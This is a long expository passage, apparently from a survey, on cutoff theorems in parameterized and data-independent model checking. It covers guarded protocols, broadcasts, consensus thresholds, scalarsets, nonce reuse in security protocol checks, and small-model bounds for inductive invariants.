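The proof turns a run of a large system, say of 100 sensors, into a run of six in which sensor 1 goes through the same changes. For each state that any sensor enters in the large run, the small system has one copy that repeats the moves of the first sensor to enter it, then stays there. So once the large run has had a sensor in *confirmed*, the small run always has one there. Every guard that lets sensor 1 move in the large run is therefore also true in the small run. A copy on its way to a new state can move too, because each guard it needs is about a state that some sensor has already entered, and a different copy is already there.

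There are at most four states, so this takes four copies besides sensor 1. If sensor 1 and process A eventually stop moving, one more copy has to keep the run going, for a total of six sensors. Copies that would have to move at the same moment take turns instead, which doesn't affect whether a formula without "next" is true. Conversely, any run of six sensors is possible in a larger system, because the extra sensors can stay idle and their presence cannot make "some other sensor is confirmed" false.

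Außerlechner, Jacobs and Khalimov (2015) proved in *Tight Cutoffs for Guarded Protocols with Fairness* that the bound cannot be lowered if a user knows only the number of states. They also extended the cutoff to b + k + 1 for properties of k copies and allowed processes that receive inputs from outside the system. But a user normally has the whole template, and Jacobs and Sakr used this in *Analyzing Guarded Protocols* to get smaller cutoffs. Their proof keeps one copy waiting for each different guard instead of one for each state, so the cutoff is the number of guards plus k + 1. With k = 1, the cutoff for the sensors, which have two guards, is 4. For a template with a hundred states and two guards, the cutoff falls from 102 to 4.

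A conjunctive guard is a condition on all other processes, so removing a process cannot make it false. Given a run of a large system, we can therefore delete every process except those the property refers to and, if necessary, one more that keeps the run going. We can also add a process to any run, because it can stay in its initial state without blocking the others. A property of k processes therefore has a cutoff of k + 1, however many states the template has. For a lock that a process may take only while no other process holds it, mutual exclusion is a property of two processes, so checking three is enough.

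This argument fails for runs that end in a deadlock, where no process can move, because the deleted processes may have been the ones blocking the rest. To preserve the deadlock, the proof keeps up to two processes in each state. One is not always enough, because a process waiting for all others to leave its state is blocked only by a second process in that state. Emerson and Kahlon's general cutoffs for conjunctive guards are therefore larger. Außerlechner and colleagues state them as 2b for formulas about process A and for global deadlocks, and 2b + 1 for formulas about one copy of B. For a template with four states, these are 8 and 9. *Analyzing Guarded Protocols* also credits Emerson and Kahlon with the cutoff of k + 1 for systems already known to be deadlock-free.

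### Fairness and processes that get stuck

Emerson and Kahlon knew that their cutoffs were of little use for liveness. Their example is a three-state lock in which a process goes from *neutral* to *trying*, then to *critical* if no other process is there, and then back. The cutoff proves mutual exclusion. But "every trying process eventually becomes critical" is false at every size, because in some runs a trying process never moves again. The user wants to consider only fair runs, in which every process keeps moving.

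In the proof for disjunctive guards, the waiting copies stop forever, so the small run is unfair even if the large one was fair. Außerlechner and colleagues fix this by using two copies for each state that has to stay occupied. One stays in the state while the other leaves and returns, and then they swap roles. If all processes in the large run eventually leave the state for good, the waiting copy leaves when the last of them does. Using two copies roughly doubles the cutoff.

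The table gives their results, where b is the number of states of B and k is the number of copies the property refers to.

| What the user checks | Disjunctive guards | With b = 4, k = 1 | Conjunctive guards | With b = 4, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a property of k copies, on all runs | b + k + 1 | 6 | k + 1 | 2 |
| a property of k copies, on fair runs | 2b + k − 1 | 8 | k + 1 | 2 |
| whether any process can get stuck | 2b − 1 | 7 | 2b − 2 | 6 |

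In the conjunctive column, the bounds with fairness require every process that keeps moving to return to its initial state again and again, which is reasonable if the guards model locks that every process eventually releases. The bound for stuck processes also requires each guard to exclude only one state. Außerlechner and colleagues proved that none of the numbers can be lowered for templates of a given size, except possibly 2b − 1 for stuck processes without fairness, where any cutoff must still grow in proportion to b. They describe Emerson and Kahlon's b + 2 as also covering global deadlocks under disjunctive guards, but *Analyzing Guarded Protocols* lists no deadlock result by Emerson and Kahlon for this case, so the later bound of 2b − 1 is safer.

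A process can be stuck forever while the others carry on, and this is harder to detect than a complete standstill. Jacobs and Sakr give the example of processes that share a file. A process may start reading if no other process is writing, and may start writing if no other process is reading or writing. With these two guards, their cutoff for fair runs is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The check shows that two readers can take turns so that one of them is always reading, and a process trying to write then waits forever. This cannot happen with two processes, because a single reader has to stop reading before it starts again. Jacobs and Sakr correct the fault by letting a process ask for read access only if no other process is waiting to write, which adds a third guard and raises the cutoff to 7.

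The second guard in this example excludes two states, so the earlier theorem did not apply. Jacobs and Sakr proved that their smaller cutoff still holds because a blocked writer can't depend on others switching endlessly between different ways of blocking it. Templates that allow such switching can require many more copies. In one of their templates, a process can get stuck with nine copies but not with eight, and two small extensions raise the number required to 19. In general, a cutoff for stuck processes under conjunctive guards must grow at least with the square of the number of states, and the number of guards does not limit it.

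Disjunctive guards also have a cutoff for one kind of property that the token-ring theorems exclude because its "for all" cannot move to the front. Checking b copies of B is enough to find out whether all copies can be in a given state at the same moment. Jacobs and Sakr left open the corresponding question for conjunctive guards. A user should also check that the guards are all of one type, because of the undecidability mentioned earlier, and that the formula has no "next". Emerson and Kahlon later proved that allowing "next" with conjunctive guards also makes the question undecidable.

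### Processes that meet in pairs

In a rendezvous, two processes meet and both change state in a single step. A disjunctive guard corresponds to a meeting in which one process keeps its state. Rendezvous systems need larger cutoffs because a process that enables another's move also leaves its own state.

Suppose a template has states numbered 0 to 10 and a twelfth state called *spent*. All processes start in state 0. When two processes in the same numbered state meet, one moves up to the next number and the other becomes spent. It therefore takes two processes to get one into state 1, four to get one into state 2, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to get one into state 10. The property "no process reaches state 10" holds for systems of up to 1,023 processes and fails for all larger ones.

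It is still easy to show that state 10 is reachable in a large enough system, without simulating a thousand processes. State 0 is reachable, and because the supply of processes is unlimited, any number of them can gather in a reachable state. State 1 is therefore reachable too, and so on up to state 10. Steven German and Prasad Sistla gave decision algorithms for systems of this kind in 1992. Their algorithm for properties of a single process takes polynomial time when all processes share one template, and doubly exponential time when there is also a controller process. As Außerlechner and colleagues note, German and Sistla did not give cutoffs, and their specifications concern one process at a time. The example shows why such an algorithm can be much more practical than a check at the cutoff.

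As described earlier, no single cutoff covers all formulas about systems of this kind. Even a single property may have no cutoff of Khalimov's kind, because the answer can keep changing with n. Suppose the only possible move is for two processes in state *start* to meet and both move to *done*. Then all n processes can finish exactly when n is even, because an odd number always leaves one over. If a process in *start* can also finish by meeting one already in *done*, then all processes can finish at every size from 2 on.

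Horn and Sangnier proved in *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* that an algorithm can decide whether a system with pairwise meetings has a cutoff. If the system has a leader, meaning one process with its own template, the problem is as hard as reachability in Petri nets, which is decidable but has an extremely high worst-case running time. Balasubramanian, Esparza and Raskin showed in 2021 that polynomial time is enough when there is no leader. A designer can therefore check whether a leaderless protocol has a cutoff before trying to prove one by hand, but the check applies only to the question of whether all processes can finish.

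### Broadcasts and a bad state that needs 16 processes

In a broadcast, one process sends a message and all the others react in the same step, each according to its current state. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (Jaber, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) studies a model that includes broadcasts, pairwise meetings and steps in which a group elects up to k members. One of its examples shows how checks at small sizes can miss a fault even when the template is small.

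The template has eleven states. Five form an outer cycle, numbered 1 to 5, and three form an inner cycle, called A, B and C. The other three are an initial state, where all processes begin; *out*, which no process ever leaves; and *error*. The only possible first step is a broadcast that puts its sender in state A and all other processes in state 1. After that, a process in the outer cycle can broadcast a step signal, which sends it to *out* and moves every other process still in a cycle one place along. A process can enter *error* only through a final broadcast, which a process in state 5 can send when all processes left in the outer cycle are in state 5 and the inner process is in state C.

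The outer group is in state 5 after 4, 9 and 14 step signals. The table follows a system of 16 processes.

| Step signals sent | Outer group | Inner process | Processes left in the outer group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | state 1 | A | 15 |
| 4 | state 5 | B | 11 |
| 9 | state 5 | A | 6 |
| 14 | state 5 | C | 1 |

Each signal uses up one process from the outer group. The run needs 16 processes: one to start it, 14 to send step signals and one to send the final broadcast. With only 15, no process is left to send the final broadcast, so the template is correct up to size 15 and fails at every larger size. If the cycle lengths p and q have no common factor, the run needs pq + 1 processes, so with lengths 10 and 11 the error first appears at size 111. The cutoff therefore grows at least as fast as the square of the number of states.

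For broadcast systems in which every process hears every other, an algorithm can decide such properties and find the template's exact cutoff. Since the processes are interchangeable, a global state is a list of how many processes are in each local state. Adding processes never prevents a broadcast, so if some list can lead to the error, every list with equal or larger counts can too. The algorithm starts from "one process in *error*" and works backwards. It computes the smallest lists from which one step leads there, then the smallest lists from which one step leads to those, until it finds nothing new. The search must end, because every infinite sequence of lists contains one that is no larger in any count than some later one. The cutoff is the smallest number of processes for which the computed set contains the list with all of them in the initial state, which is 16 in the example.

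But the backward search has no useful time limit. Earlier work had proved that no algorithm for this problem runs in primitive recursive time. A function is primitive recursive if a program can compute it with loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop starts. Powers are primitive recursive, and so are towers of powers whose height depends on the input. Jaber and colleagues conclude that the cutoffs must grow just as fast. One way to see this is to assume a primitive recursive bound on the cutoff. A checker could then calculate the bound c and visit every list of counts with c processes. For a template with b states there are at most (c + 1)ᵇ such lists, so the whole check would take primitive recursive time, which contradicts the earlier result.

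Broadcasts have this power because they can empty a state in one step. If the number of processes in a state represents a counter's value, a broadcast can reset the counter to zero by moving them all out. A reset is weaker than a test for zero because it does not reveal whether the counter was already zero. However, any processes moved out by mistake are lost, and a designer can build a very long computation that reaches its last step only if none are lost. The smallest system that can complete such a computation must be enormous.

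### Restrictions that make broadcast cutoffs small again

The error in the 16-process example depends on many processes each doing something once. Jaber and colleagues give conditions under which a process can reach the bad state without such help. They call a move free if it is private, if the process makes it as the sender of a broadcast, or if a receiver goes from the same state to the same destination as the sender. If every path from the initial state to the bad state consists of free moves, the cutoff is m, the number of processes that must be in the bad state together for the property to fail. A more general version allows other moves, as long as a process that leaves a free path can always get back to one. A program can check these conditions on the template in polynomial time.

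The model also includes conjunctive guards. Combining these with broadcasts makes safety undecidable unless the combination is restricted, so the model adds a condition. Roughly, if a step takes its senders into a set of states that some guard refers to, it must also take all receivers into that set. An extra process then cannot lag behind and block a guard that would be true in a smaller system. Algorithms that proceed in rounds often meet this condition, since all processes enter the next round together.

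One example is a group of smoke detectors that should choose at most two members to call the fire department. The property fails only if at least three detectors call, so the cutoff is 3. Across seven benchmarks with 5 to 26 states, the cutoffs are between 2 and 5, and verification takes between 0.12 and 17.1 seconds. The benchmarks include a lock service modelled on Google's Chubby, with a cutoff of 2, and a landing protocol for small airports proposed by NASA, with a cutoff of 5. Without the cutoffs, no check of more than nine processes finished within 30 minutes. The conditions were designed with such applications in mind, so the benchmarks don't show how often other broadcast systems satisfy them. The results also assume that the agreement protocols these systems use to choose leaders or values are correct.

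### Consensus algorithms that count votes

Those agreement protocols need a separate proof. In the consensus problem, each process starts with a value, and all of them must eventually decide on the same one even if some crash or messages get lost. Consensus algorithms usually compare vote counts with a threshold. In the one-third rule, for instance, every process sends its current value to all others in each round. If a process receives values from more than two thirds of all processes, it adopts the most frequent one, choosing the smallest if there is a tie. If those values are all the same, it also decides on that value.

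A threshold of two thirds of n changes with n, so the template is not fixed in the sense used so far. Marić, Sprenger and Basin (2017) nevertheless proved in *Cutoff Bounds for Consensus Algorithms* that an algorithm of this kind is correct for every number of processes if and only if it is correct for exactly 2d + 1 processes, where d is the least common denominator of the thresholds. For "most frequent value" rules, the user halves the threshold before computing d, because with only two possible values, the more frequent one has at least half of the votes received. The one-third rule has the thresholds 2/3 and, after halving, 1/3, so d is 3 and the cutoff is 7. Paxos, a widely used consensus algorithm, relies on majorities, so d is 2 and the cutoff is 5.

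The proof relies on such an algorithm checking only which thresholds a group of votes exceeds, never the exact count. Suppose that five of 13 processes hold the value 0 and eight hold 1. Both groups are larger than a third of 13, and neither is larger than two thirds. With seven processes, the same is true of groups of four and three. The proof follows a faulty run of the large system and shows that seven processes can repeat it with groups that exceed the relevant thresholds whenever the original groups do. Marić and colleagues prove that 2d + 1 is the smallest size that allows every such combination. The hardest part is a round in which processes may adopt a value and decide at the same time, because both updates have to match the large run.

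Checking two input values, 0 and 1, is enough to cover any ordered set of values, provided that no round uses the "smallest value received" rule together with the "all values equal" rule. One algorithm that combines these rules in a round always terminates with two values but may run forever with three.

All the algorithms they examined have a cutoff of 5 or 7. Checking agreement for Paxos took 0.89 seconds and visited about 1.1 million states, while checking the one-third rule took 0.04 seconds. They also cite a study of 198 bug reports from distributed systems, in which three or fewer processes were enough to trigger 98% of the bugs. Testing with three processes is therefore a good way to find bugs, but proving these algorithms correct this way requires checking five or seven.

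The theorem covers algorithms written in a particular specification language. All processes run the same code in rounds and only pass on values they have received, and the conditions for updates must form an order from weakest to strongest. Each algorithm also includes assumptions about which messages arrive, since consensus may be impossible without them. Faulty processes may crash but may not send false information. For protocols outside this language, *Automating Cutoff based Verification of Distributed Protocols* (2023) describes a method that looks for a cutoff separately for each protocol.

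### Bounding the length of a run instead of the number of processes

Some algorithms must tolerate Byzantine faults, in which a faulty process may send different messages to different recipients. Their thresholds typically involve t, the largest number of faults the algorithm must tolerate. A threshold such as t + 1 is not a fixed fraction of n, so the formula 2d + 1 does not apply. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (Konnov, Lazić and colleagues, 2023) describes another approach, which leaves the number of processes open and bounds the number of steps in a counterexample.

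Their main example is an algorithm for passing on a message reliably when n is greater than 3t. A process that has the message sends an echo to everyone. A process that receives t + 1 echoes sends one too, because at least one of them must come from a correct process. A process that receives n − t echoes accepts the message. A threshold automaton represents this as a small diagram of states and rules, with a variable x that counts the echoes sent by correct processes. If f processes are actually faulty, they can add up to f more echoes, so the two conditions become x ≥ t + 1 − f and x ≥ n − t − f.

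Correct processes cannot take back an echo, so x never decreases, and each condition changes from false to true at most once. A run therefore has at most three segments, separated by the moments when a condition becomes true. Within a segment, the order of moves does not affect the final result. One can therefore rearrange them so that all processes following the same rule move together, and treat "37 processes follow rule 3" as a single step. Any run, however long, then becomes a short list of steps in which the number of processes taking each step is unknown.

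For each possible order of events, the tool expresses the steps and a violation of the property as arithmetic constraints. The unknowns are n, t, f and the number of processes that take each step. A solver then searches for numbers that satisfy the constraints. A solution gives a system size and a run that violates the property. If no order has a solution, the algorithm satisfies the property for all n, t and f that it allows. For liveness properties, the tool looks for runs that end in a loop, and it may have to repeat each rule two or three times in a segment.

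Synchronous algorithms, in which all processes move together in rounds, need a different argument because conditions can become false again. In the FloodMin algorithm, each process repeatedly adopts the smallest value it receives. If a crashing process passes the value 0 to just one other process, which then crashes in the same way, the 0 can take f + 1 rounds to reach everyone. But two rounds are enough to reach the same final state if the first process passes the 0 to several others at once and they all crash together. The diameter is the number of rounds within which every reachable state can be reached. For the synchronous algorithms that Konnov and colleagues took from the literature, it is between 1 and 8 for all values of n, t and f, so searching for violations up to that length covers systems of every size. Their procedure tests one candidate diameter after another. It may run forever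 on other algorithms, since some have no such bound and the general problem is undecidable.

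## Bounding the number of data values to check

The consensus algorithms above usually need checking with only two input values, because they do little with a value except pass it on. Many other programs also handle data without regard to its contents, such as a network protocol delivering a file or a cache storing a word. For such programs, a check with a few values can often cover a set of 2⁶⁴ values or even an infinite one.

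### Programs that only copy and compare

Lazić, Newcomb and Roscoe, in *On model checking data-independent systems with arrays without reset*, call a program data-independent with respect to a type if it can only input, output and assign values of that type and test two of them for equality. The grammar of their programming language enforces this. It also lets a command give a data variable an arbitrary value, but it has no way to add data variables, order them or compare them with a fixed number.

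Suppose such a program has a run in which x is 17 and y is 42. If we replace 17 with "apple" and 42 with "pear" throughout, the result is another possible run. Every equality test gives the same answer, because a one-to-one renaming keeps equal values equal and different values different. Copying still works, and a command that picks an arbitrary value could just as well have picked the renamed one. The program's true-or-false variables therefore change in the same way in both runs, so a property that refers only to them is either true in both or false in both. As Lazić and colleagues note, only the number of possible data values can affect such a property.

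If a program never compares its data at all, even a renaming that turns different values into the same value gives a possible run.

### Checking a buffer with three colours

Pierre Wolper used this stronger kind of data independence in 1986 to check buffers, which should deliver every message exactly once and in the order sent. Stating this directly for an infinite set of possible messages would take infinitely many formulas, one for each message or pair of messages. Wolper's method needs only three values, usually called white, red and blue. The sender sends any number of white messages, then one red, more whites, one blue, and only whites after that. The receiver must get exactly one red message and later exactly one blue one.

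To see why this is enough, suppose a buffer mishandles some sequence of messages. We can number the messages in the order sent and colour the ones involved in the fault. The buffer's behaviour doesn't depend on what the messages contain, so the same fault occurs when colours replace the contents. In the table, the sender sends six messages, of which number 3 is red, number 5 is blue and the rest are white.

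| Fault | Order of delivery | What the receiver sees |
|---|---|---|
| message 3 is lost | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | no red |
| message 3 arrives twice | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 | two reds |
| message 5 overtakes message 3 | 1, 2, 5, 3, 4, 6 | blue before red |

The checker explores every position for the red and blue messages, so it covers a fault in any message or pair of messages. Two values would also be enough if the user ran two checks. The first would send a single red message among white ones to detect loss and duplication. The second would send white messages followed by red ones to detect reordering.

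The method gives the wrong answer for some buffers that compare messages. Suppose a buffer discards any message equal to the one before it. The red and blue messages always differ from their predecessors, so each arrives once and in order, and the buffer passes the check. But the buffer loses the second copy when a user sends the same message twice in a row.

The exercises for the model checker Spin apply Wolper's method to a sliding-window protocol, which numbers its messages and resends any that the receiver doesn't acknowledge. Their formula requires that, if a red message is sent, the system eventually reaches a state in which red has arrived and blue has not. This rules out losing the red message or letting the blue one overtake it, but it doesn't rule out duplication, because the model records red's arrival in a true-or-false variable, which a second red leaves unchanged. To rule out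 duplication, the user has to add a condition that no red arrives once this variable is true.

The protocol also does arithmetic on its sequence numbers, which run from 0 to 3 in the model. It is data-independent only with respect to the message contents, so the result holds for any contents but not for other ranges of sequence numbers.

### Counting the values

Programs that do compare their data may need more than three values. Ranko Lazić's 1999 doctoral thesis developed bounds, called thresholds, on how many values these programs need. In *A unifying approach to data-independence*, Lazić and Nowak (2000) define data independence by a system's behaviour instead of its program text, so the definition applies to many languages. Their two theorems reduce verification for all data sets to verification for finitely many finite ones, if the system and the specification are both data-independent.

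A simple threshold is the sum of three numbers: how many values the program can store at once, how many the specification has to store, and how many new values can arrive in one step. With that many values, the checker can simulate any run over a larger set by matching, at each step, which of the current values are equal. When the larger run brings in a new value, the checker can use any value that neither the program nor the specification currently holds, even if that value appeared earlier in the run.

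For example, suppose a filter should forward a message only if it differs from the last two it forwarded. The program stores two values, the specification records the last two outputs, and one message arrives at a time, so five values are enough. Checking with five values also covers smaller sets, because the property is a safety property and any run with fewer values is also possible with five.

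Suppose a faulty filter updates only one of its two stored values. With two possible messages, both the faulty filter and the correct one forward at most one message and then discard everything, because both possible values are now stored. A check with two values therefore cannot detect the mistake. With three values p, q and r, where p is the stored value that never changes, the faulty filter can forward q, r and then q again, and the check with five values finds this run.

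The count works only if the specification does not depend on a value that it never reveals. Wang, Roscoe and Lazić use a condition called Norm, which ensures that hidden or unrecorded data variables in the specification cause no problems. Suppose, for example, that the specification requires some value never to appear in the output, and the program keeps outputting arbitrary values. If the set of values is finite, some run outputs all of them and violates the requirement, but if the set is infinite, every finite run leaves some value out. So for finite runs, no check with a finite set gives the right answer for the infinite set.

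### A data type that forbids the wrong operations

The methods so far require the user to recognise that a program is data-independent. Ip and Dill (1993), in *Better Verification Through Symmetry*, instead added a type called scalarset to the language of Murphi, a model checker developed at Stanford. A scalarset is a finite set with no order. A program can assign its values, compare them for equality and use them to index an array, but it cannot do arithmetic on them, compare them with "less than" or refer to them by named constants. A loop may run over all the values, but no iteration may change a variable that another iteration reads or changes, so the order of the iterations cannot affect the result. The compiler can report forbidden operations.

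Murphi uses these restrictions to avoid exploring equivalent states. In a lock with two processes, the state where A is critical and B is waiting is equivalent to the state where B is critical and A is waiting. Murphi replaces each new state it finds with a representative of all the states that differ from it only by a renaming. The renaming must also apply to values stored elsewhere. For example, if a memory directory records that processor 1 holds a copy and the renaming swaps processors 1 and 2, the directory must now record that processor 2 holds it.

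Ip and Dill tested this on the cache protocol of DASH, a multiprocessor built at Stanford. Full reduction tries every renaming and picks a unique representative. Partial reduction is quicker but sometimes keeps several equivalent states.

| Processors | Without symmetry | Full reduction | Partial reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,694 states, 12 seconds | 425 states, 48 seconds | 429 states, 7 seconds |
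| 3 | 91,254 states, 23 minutes | 7,741 states, 4.5 hours | 9,002 states, 13 minutes |
| 4 | more than 80 megabytes | more than 36 hours | 206,169 states, 36 hours |

With three processors, partial reduction removed 90% of the states and full reduction 92%, but full reduction took about twenty times as long. The number of states still grows quickly with the number of processors, so these reductions decrease the computation needed for each check but don't provide a cutoff for the number of processors.

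Ip and Dill prove a bound on the number of data values to check. If a scalarset never indexes an array, the reduced state graph stops growing once the set reaches a certain size, even if the set is then made infinite. They call this data saturation. It happens because a state can hold only a limited number of different values, and all the unused ones are interchangeable. For the cache protocol, their bound is (number of processors + 1) × number of addresses, which is 4 for three processors and one address.

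The runs in the table used a one-bit memory word, which has only two values. By Ip and Dill's formula, covering every word size takes three values with two processors, four with three, and five with four. The table therefore measures the savings from symmetry but doesn't verify the protocol for larger words.

Newer tools, such as the model checker FizzBee, use the same idea. FizzBee's guide to *symmetry reduction* describes a method that gives a program the values currently in use plus one fresh value. One fresh value is enough because all fresh values lead to equivalent states.

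### Security protocols with an unlimited supply of nonces

Participants in a security protocol often create a nonce, a random number used only once, to show that a reply is recent. They may also create a new key for each session. Over time they need an unlimited number of values, but FDR, a model checker widely used for such protocols, accepts only finite sets. The University of Oxford's *Security Protocols* page describes FDR as excellent for finding attacks on small instances, but notes that when FDR found no attack, users could not conclude that the protocol was secure.

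In 1999, Roscoe and Broadfoot bounded the number of nonces a model needs by reusing them. Suppose two honest participants each run one session at a time and store two nonces, their own and their partner's. At most four nonces are then in use, however many sessions have already taken place. Once no honest participant stores a particular nonce, the model replaces every copy in the intruder's memory with a single stand-in value. It can then issue the original nonce again as new.

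Using one stand-in for many old nonces makes different values equal, so it is not a one-to-one renaming. It is still safe if honest participants continue only when two values match, because treating old nonces as equal can then make more comparisons succeed, without taking any options away from the intruder. The check may report an impossible attack, but it cannot miss a real one. This argument fails if a participant takes some action because two nonces differ.

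Broadfoot and Roscoe (2004) say that a finite check could in this way justify systems whose participants run the protocol an unbounded number of times. The proof applies to a model in which encryption is unbreakable and nobody can guess a nonce. It does not automatically cover an unbounded number of simultaneous sessions, because each one can keep more nonces in use. In *Modelling unbounded parallel sessions of security protocols in CSP*, Kleiner and Roscoe justify a simpler model that widens the scope of the proofs and makes the checks far more efficient.

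Roscoe and Broadfoot wrote the scripts for their 1999 case studies by hand, which was slow and error-prone. In *Automating Data Independence* (2000), Broadfoot, Lowe and Roscoe built the method into Casper, a program that translates protocol descriptions into input for FDR.

### What breaks the bound, and what a type checker catches

The table lists common features that invalidate a simple count of stored values, and shows whether a type checker for scalarsets would reject them.

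| Feature | Example | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|
| arithmetic | an alarm sounds if two readings add up to 1,000 | yes |
| ordering | the participant with the highest number becomes leader | yes |
| constants with a special meaning | the value 0 means "no owner" | yes |
| hashing | two messages count as equal if their checksums match | only if the model includes the checksum |
| use as an address | an array records which values have already arrived | no |
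| conditions on the whole set | "there are at least ten different values" | no |

Special constants are the easiest to handle. A renaming must leave each constant unchanged, so the user adds one value to the threshold for each constant. If the filter above treated one message as a reset signal, it would need six values instead of five. Lazić and Nowak extend their theorems to programs with constants and to programs that can test values for a property, such as being a valid address.

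If a system compares values by order, most renamings no longer work, because swapping two values can change which is larger. Renamings that preserve the order may still map runs to runs, so a bound can exist, but it needs a different proof. If the system does arithmetic on the values, there is usually no useful renaming. In the alarm example, a check with the readings 0 to 4 would never reach the total of 1,000.

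A hash function turns a value into a number, and different values can give the same number. The tutorial *Exploiting Symmetry* describes scalarsets in another model checker, SMV, which doesn't allow them to be mixed with other types. A hash written into the model would therefore cause an error, but designers often leave such details out. If the model compares whole messages and the real program compares 32-bit checksums, the type checker reports no error, even though the program treats some different messages as equal. Type checking also doesn't help with a trained language model, where one can only rename inputs and compare the outputs.

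Scalarsets may index arrays because this preserves the symmetry between values, but an array lets a program keep track of more values than it has variables for. Suppose a program has one message variable and an array with a mark for each possible message. Whenever an unmarked message arrives, the program marks it and moves to its next control state. It reports an error after marking the hundredth message. This program follows the scalarset rules, but the error is possible only if there are at least a hundred different messages. A user who wants a bound must therefore check separately that the type never indexes an array. The user must also check that no condition ranges over the whole set, because such a condition can depend directly on the set's size.

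Lazić and colleagues developed a method for programs whose arrays use one data-independent type for addresses and another for values. It treats both types as infinite and translates the program into one without arrays. If a property holds for all runs of the translated program, it holds for the original program with any finite sets of addresses and values. If the property fails, the failure may occur only when the sets are infinite, so the method can reject a correct program. This does not happen when checking whether the program can reach a bad state, because a run that reaches one uses only finitely many addresses and values, so it is also possible with finite sets.

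The method does not allow a command that resets a whole array at once. Lazić and colleagues used it to verify an interface that stores data in several unreliable memories. They showed that until a given number of faults have occurred, every read returns the last value written to that address, whatever the size of the memory and the type of data.

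## Checking an invariant on small instances

The bounds so far depend on how processes communicate or on what a program does with its data. A bound can also follow from the logical form of a statement alone. This helps prove safety, because the statement "some step breaks this invariant" often has a suitable form even when the system has no known cutoff.

### Keeping only the named elements

A first-order formula describes a structure, which is a set of elements with relations between them. It may also contain constants, which are names for particular elements. A formula is satisfiable if some structure makes it true. In 1928, Paul Bernays and Moses Schönfinkel studied formulas in which every "there exists" comes before every "for all" and which contain no function symbols. Frank Ramsey extended their work to formulas with equality in 1930. The resulting theorem gives a small-model property: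 if such a formula has c constants and k existential variables and is satisfiable at all, then some structure with at most c + k elements makes it true. (If c + k is zero, one element is enough.)

To prove this, take any structure that makes the formula true, however large. Choose an element for each existential variable, keep these elements and the ones that the constants name, and delete the rest. The relations between the remaining elements do not change. The "for all" part held for every element of the large structure, so it still holds for those that remain.

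For example, the following formula describes a computer network with a constant called *server*:

∃x ∃y ∀z. x ≠ y ∧ ¬link(x, y) ∧ ¬link(y, x) ∧ link(z, server)

An example is the formula that holds when two computers, x and y, have no link between them in either direction and every computer has a link to the server. It has one constant (the server) and two existential variables (x and y), so the bound is 3. If a network of 500 computers satisfies the formula, so does the network that consists only of x, y and the server. A program can therefore settle whether the formula is satisfiable by trying networks of up to three computers. Three computers have nine possible links, counting links from a computer to itself, so there are 2⁹ = 512 ways to choose them.

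A single function symbol can destroy the bound. Let *first* be a constant and *next* a function, and consider this formula:

∀x ∀y. next(x) ≠ first ∧ (x ≠ y → next(x) ≠ next(y))

It has one constant and no existential variables, so the bound would be 1. The formula is true of the whole numbers from 0 upwards, with 0 as *first* and x + 1 as *next*, but no finite structure satisfies it. In a set of n elements, *next* would need n different values, so one of them would be *first*. The proof fails because keeping *first* requires keeping next(first), next(next(first)), and so on without end. A "there exists" after a "for all" causes the same problem, since choosing a y for each x defines a function.

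Some functions are harmless, such as one from processes to memory addresses when no function leads back. Each process we keep then adds one address, which adds no further elements. Quantifier order also stops mattering if every relation describes a single element, as "is waiting" does. Leopold Löwenheim proved a small-model property for such formulas in 1915. The k relations divide the elements into at most 2ᵏ kinds, and if the formula doesn't use equality, one element of each kind is enough. *Checking Deadlock-Freedom of Parametric Component-Based Systems* (2018) uses this result to show that its deadlock checks are decidable, but in practice it passes them to a solver for sets, which avoids listing the structures.

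### Proving safety one step at a time

An inductive invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. If it also excludes the bad states, the system is safe, because every reachable state satisfies the invariant.

One example is a lock with a shared bit, *free*, which is initially true. Each process is *idle*, *trying*, *critical* or *exiting*. A trying process can become critical only if *free* is true, and it sets *free* to false in the same step. An exiting process sets *free* back to true and becomes idle. Mutual exclusion holds at every size but is not an inductive invariant. If process 1 is critical, process 2 is trying and *free* is true, the state satisfies mutual exclusion, but process 2 can become critical in the next step. This state is unreachable, but an inductive invariant must be preserved by every step from any state that satisfies it, reachable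 or not. A proof therefore needs a stronger condition that excludes this state.

Suppose somebody proposes a condition of the form "every process i satisfies ψ(i)". A step breaks it if all of the following hold:

- before the step, every process satisfies ψ;
- some process h moves, and every other process changes as that move prescribes;
- after the step, some process i violates ψ.

The only existential variables are h and i, and we can move both to the front of the formula. The local states before and after the step are relations on single processes. If the system has shared variables that hold process numbers, such as "the client now being served", each adds two constants, its value before the step and its value after. With v such variables, the theorem gives a bound of 2v + 2 processes. If a step breaks the condition in a system of a thousand processes, we can delete every process except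 h, i and those the shared variables hold before or after the step, and the same step breaks the condition in the smaller system.

*Automatic Deductive Verification with Invisible Invariants* (Pnueli, Ruah and Zuck, 2001) proves this bound by the same argument and gives the variants in the table. The smaller bounds apply if a step can change a shared process number only by copying another shared process number or using the number of the process that moves, because the values after the step then refer to no additional processes.

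| The invariant is about | Any new process numbers | Only copied process numbers | With v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| every single process | 2v + 2 | v + 2 | 4 or 3 |
| every pair of processes | 2v + 3 | v + 3 | 5 or 4 |

These bounds don't depend on the number of local states, because the small system only has to reproduce one step, which may start from a state that no run reaches. The cutoffs for guards and broadcasts had to preserve a whole run, which may need many processes to reach the bad state.

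The broadcast template described earlier, which is correct up to size 15 and fails from size 16 on, shows the difference. It has no shared process numbers, so the bound for an invariant about pairs is 3. A checker finds no error at size 3. But any proposed invariant that excludes *error* must fail the step check at size 2 or 3, because passing it up to size 3 would prove the template correct at every size. Suppose, for instance, that the invariant allows exactly the pairs of local states that occur together in runs of three processes. It then allows an unreachable state in which all three processes are in state 1 of the outer cycle and none are in the inner cycle. After one step signal from that state, two processes are in state 2, a pair that no run of three processes produces, so the check fails.

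The theorem requires processes to compare process numbers only for equality, as with the data-independent values in the last section. Pnueli and colleagues also rule out arrays that assign a process number to each process. A linked list of processes would need such an array, which is a function like *next* above.

### Generating the invariant from a small instance

The method still needs a candidate invariant. Pnueli and colleagues find candidates automatically, using a heuristic that generalizes from the reachable states of a small system. They call these invisible invariants because the program generates and checks them without showing them to the user.

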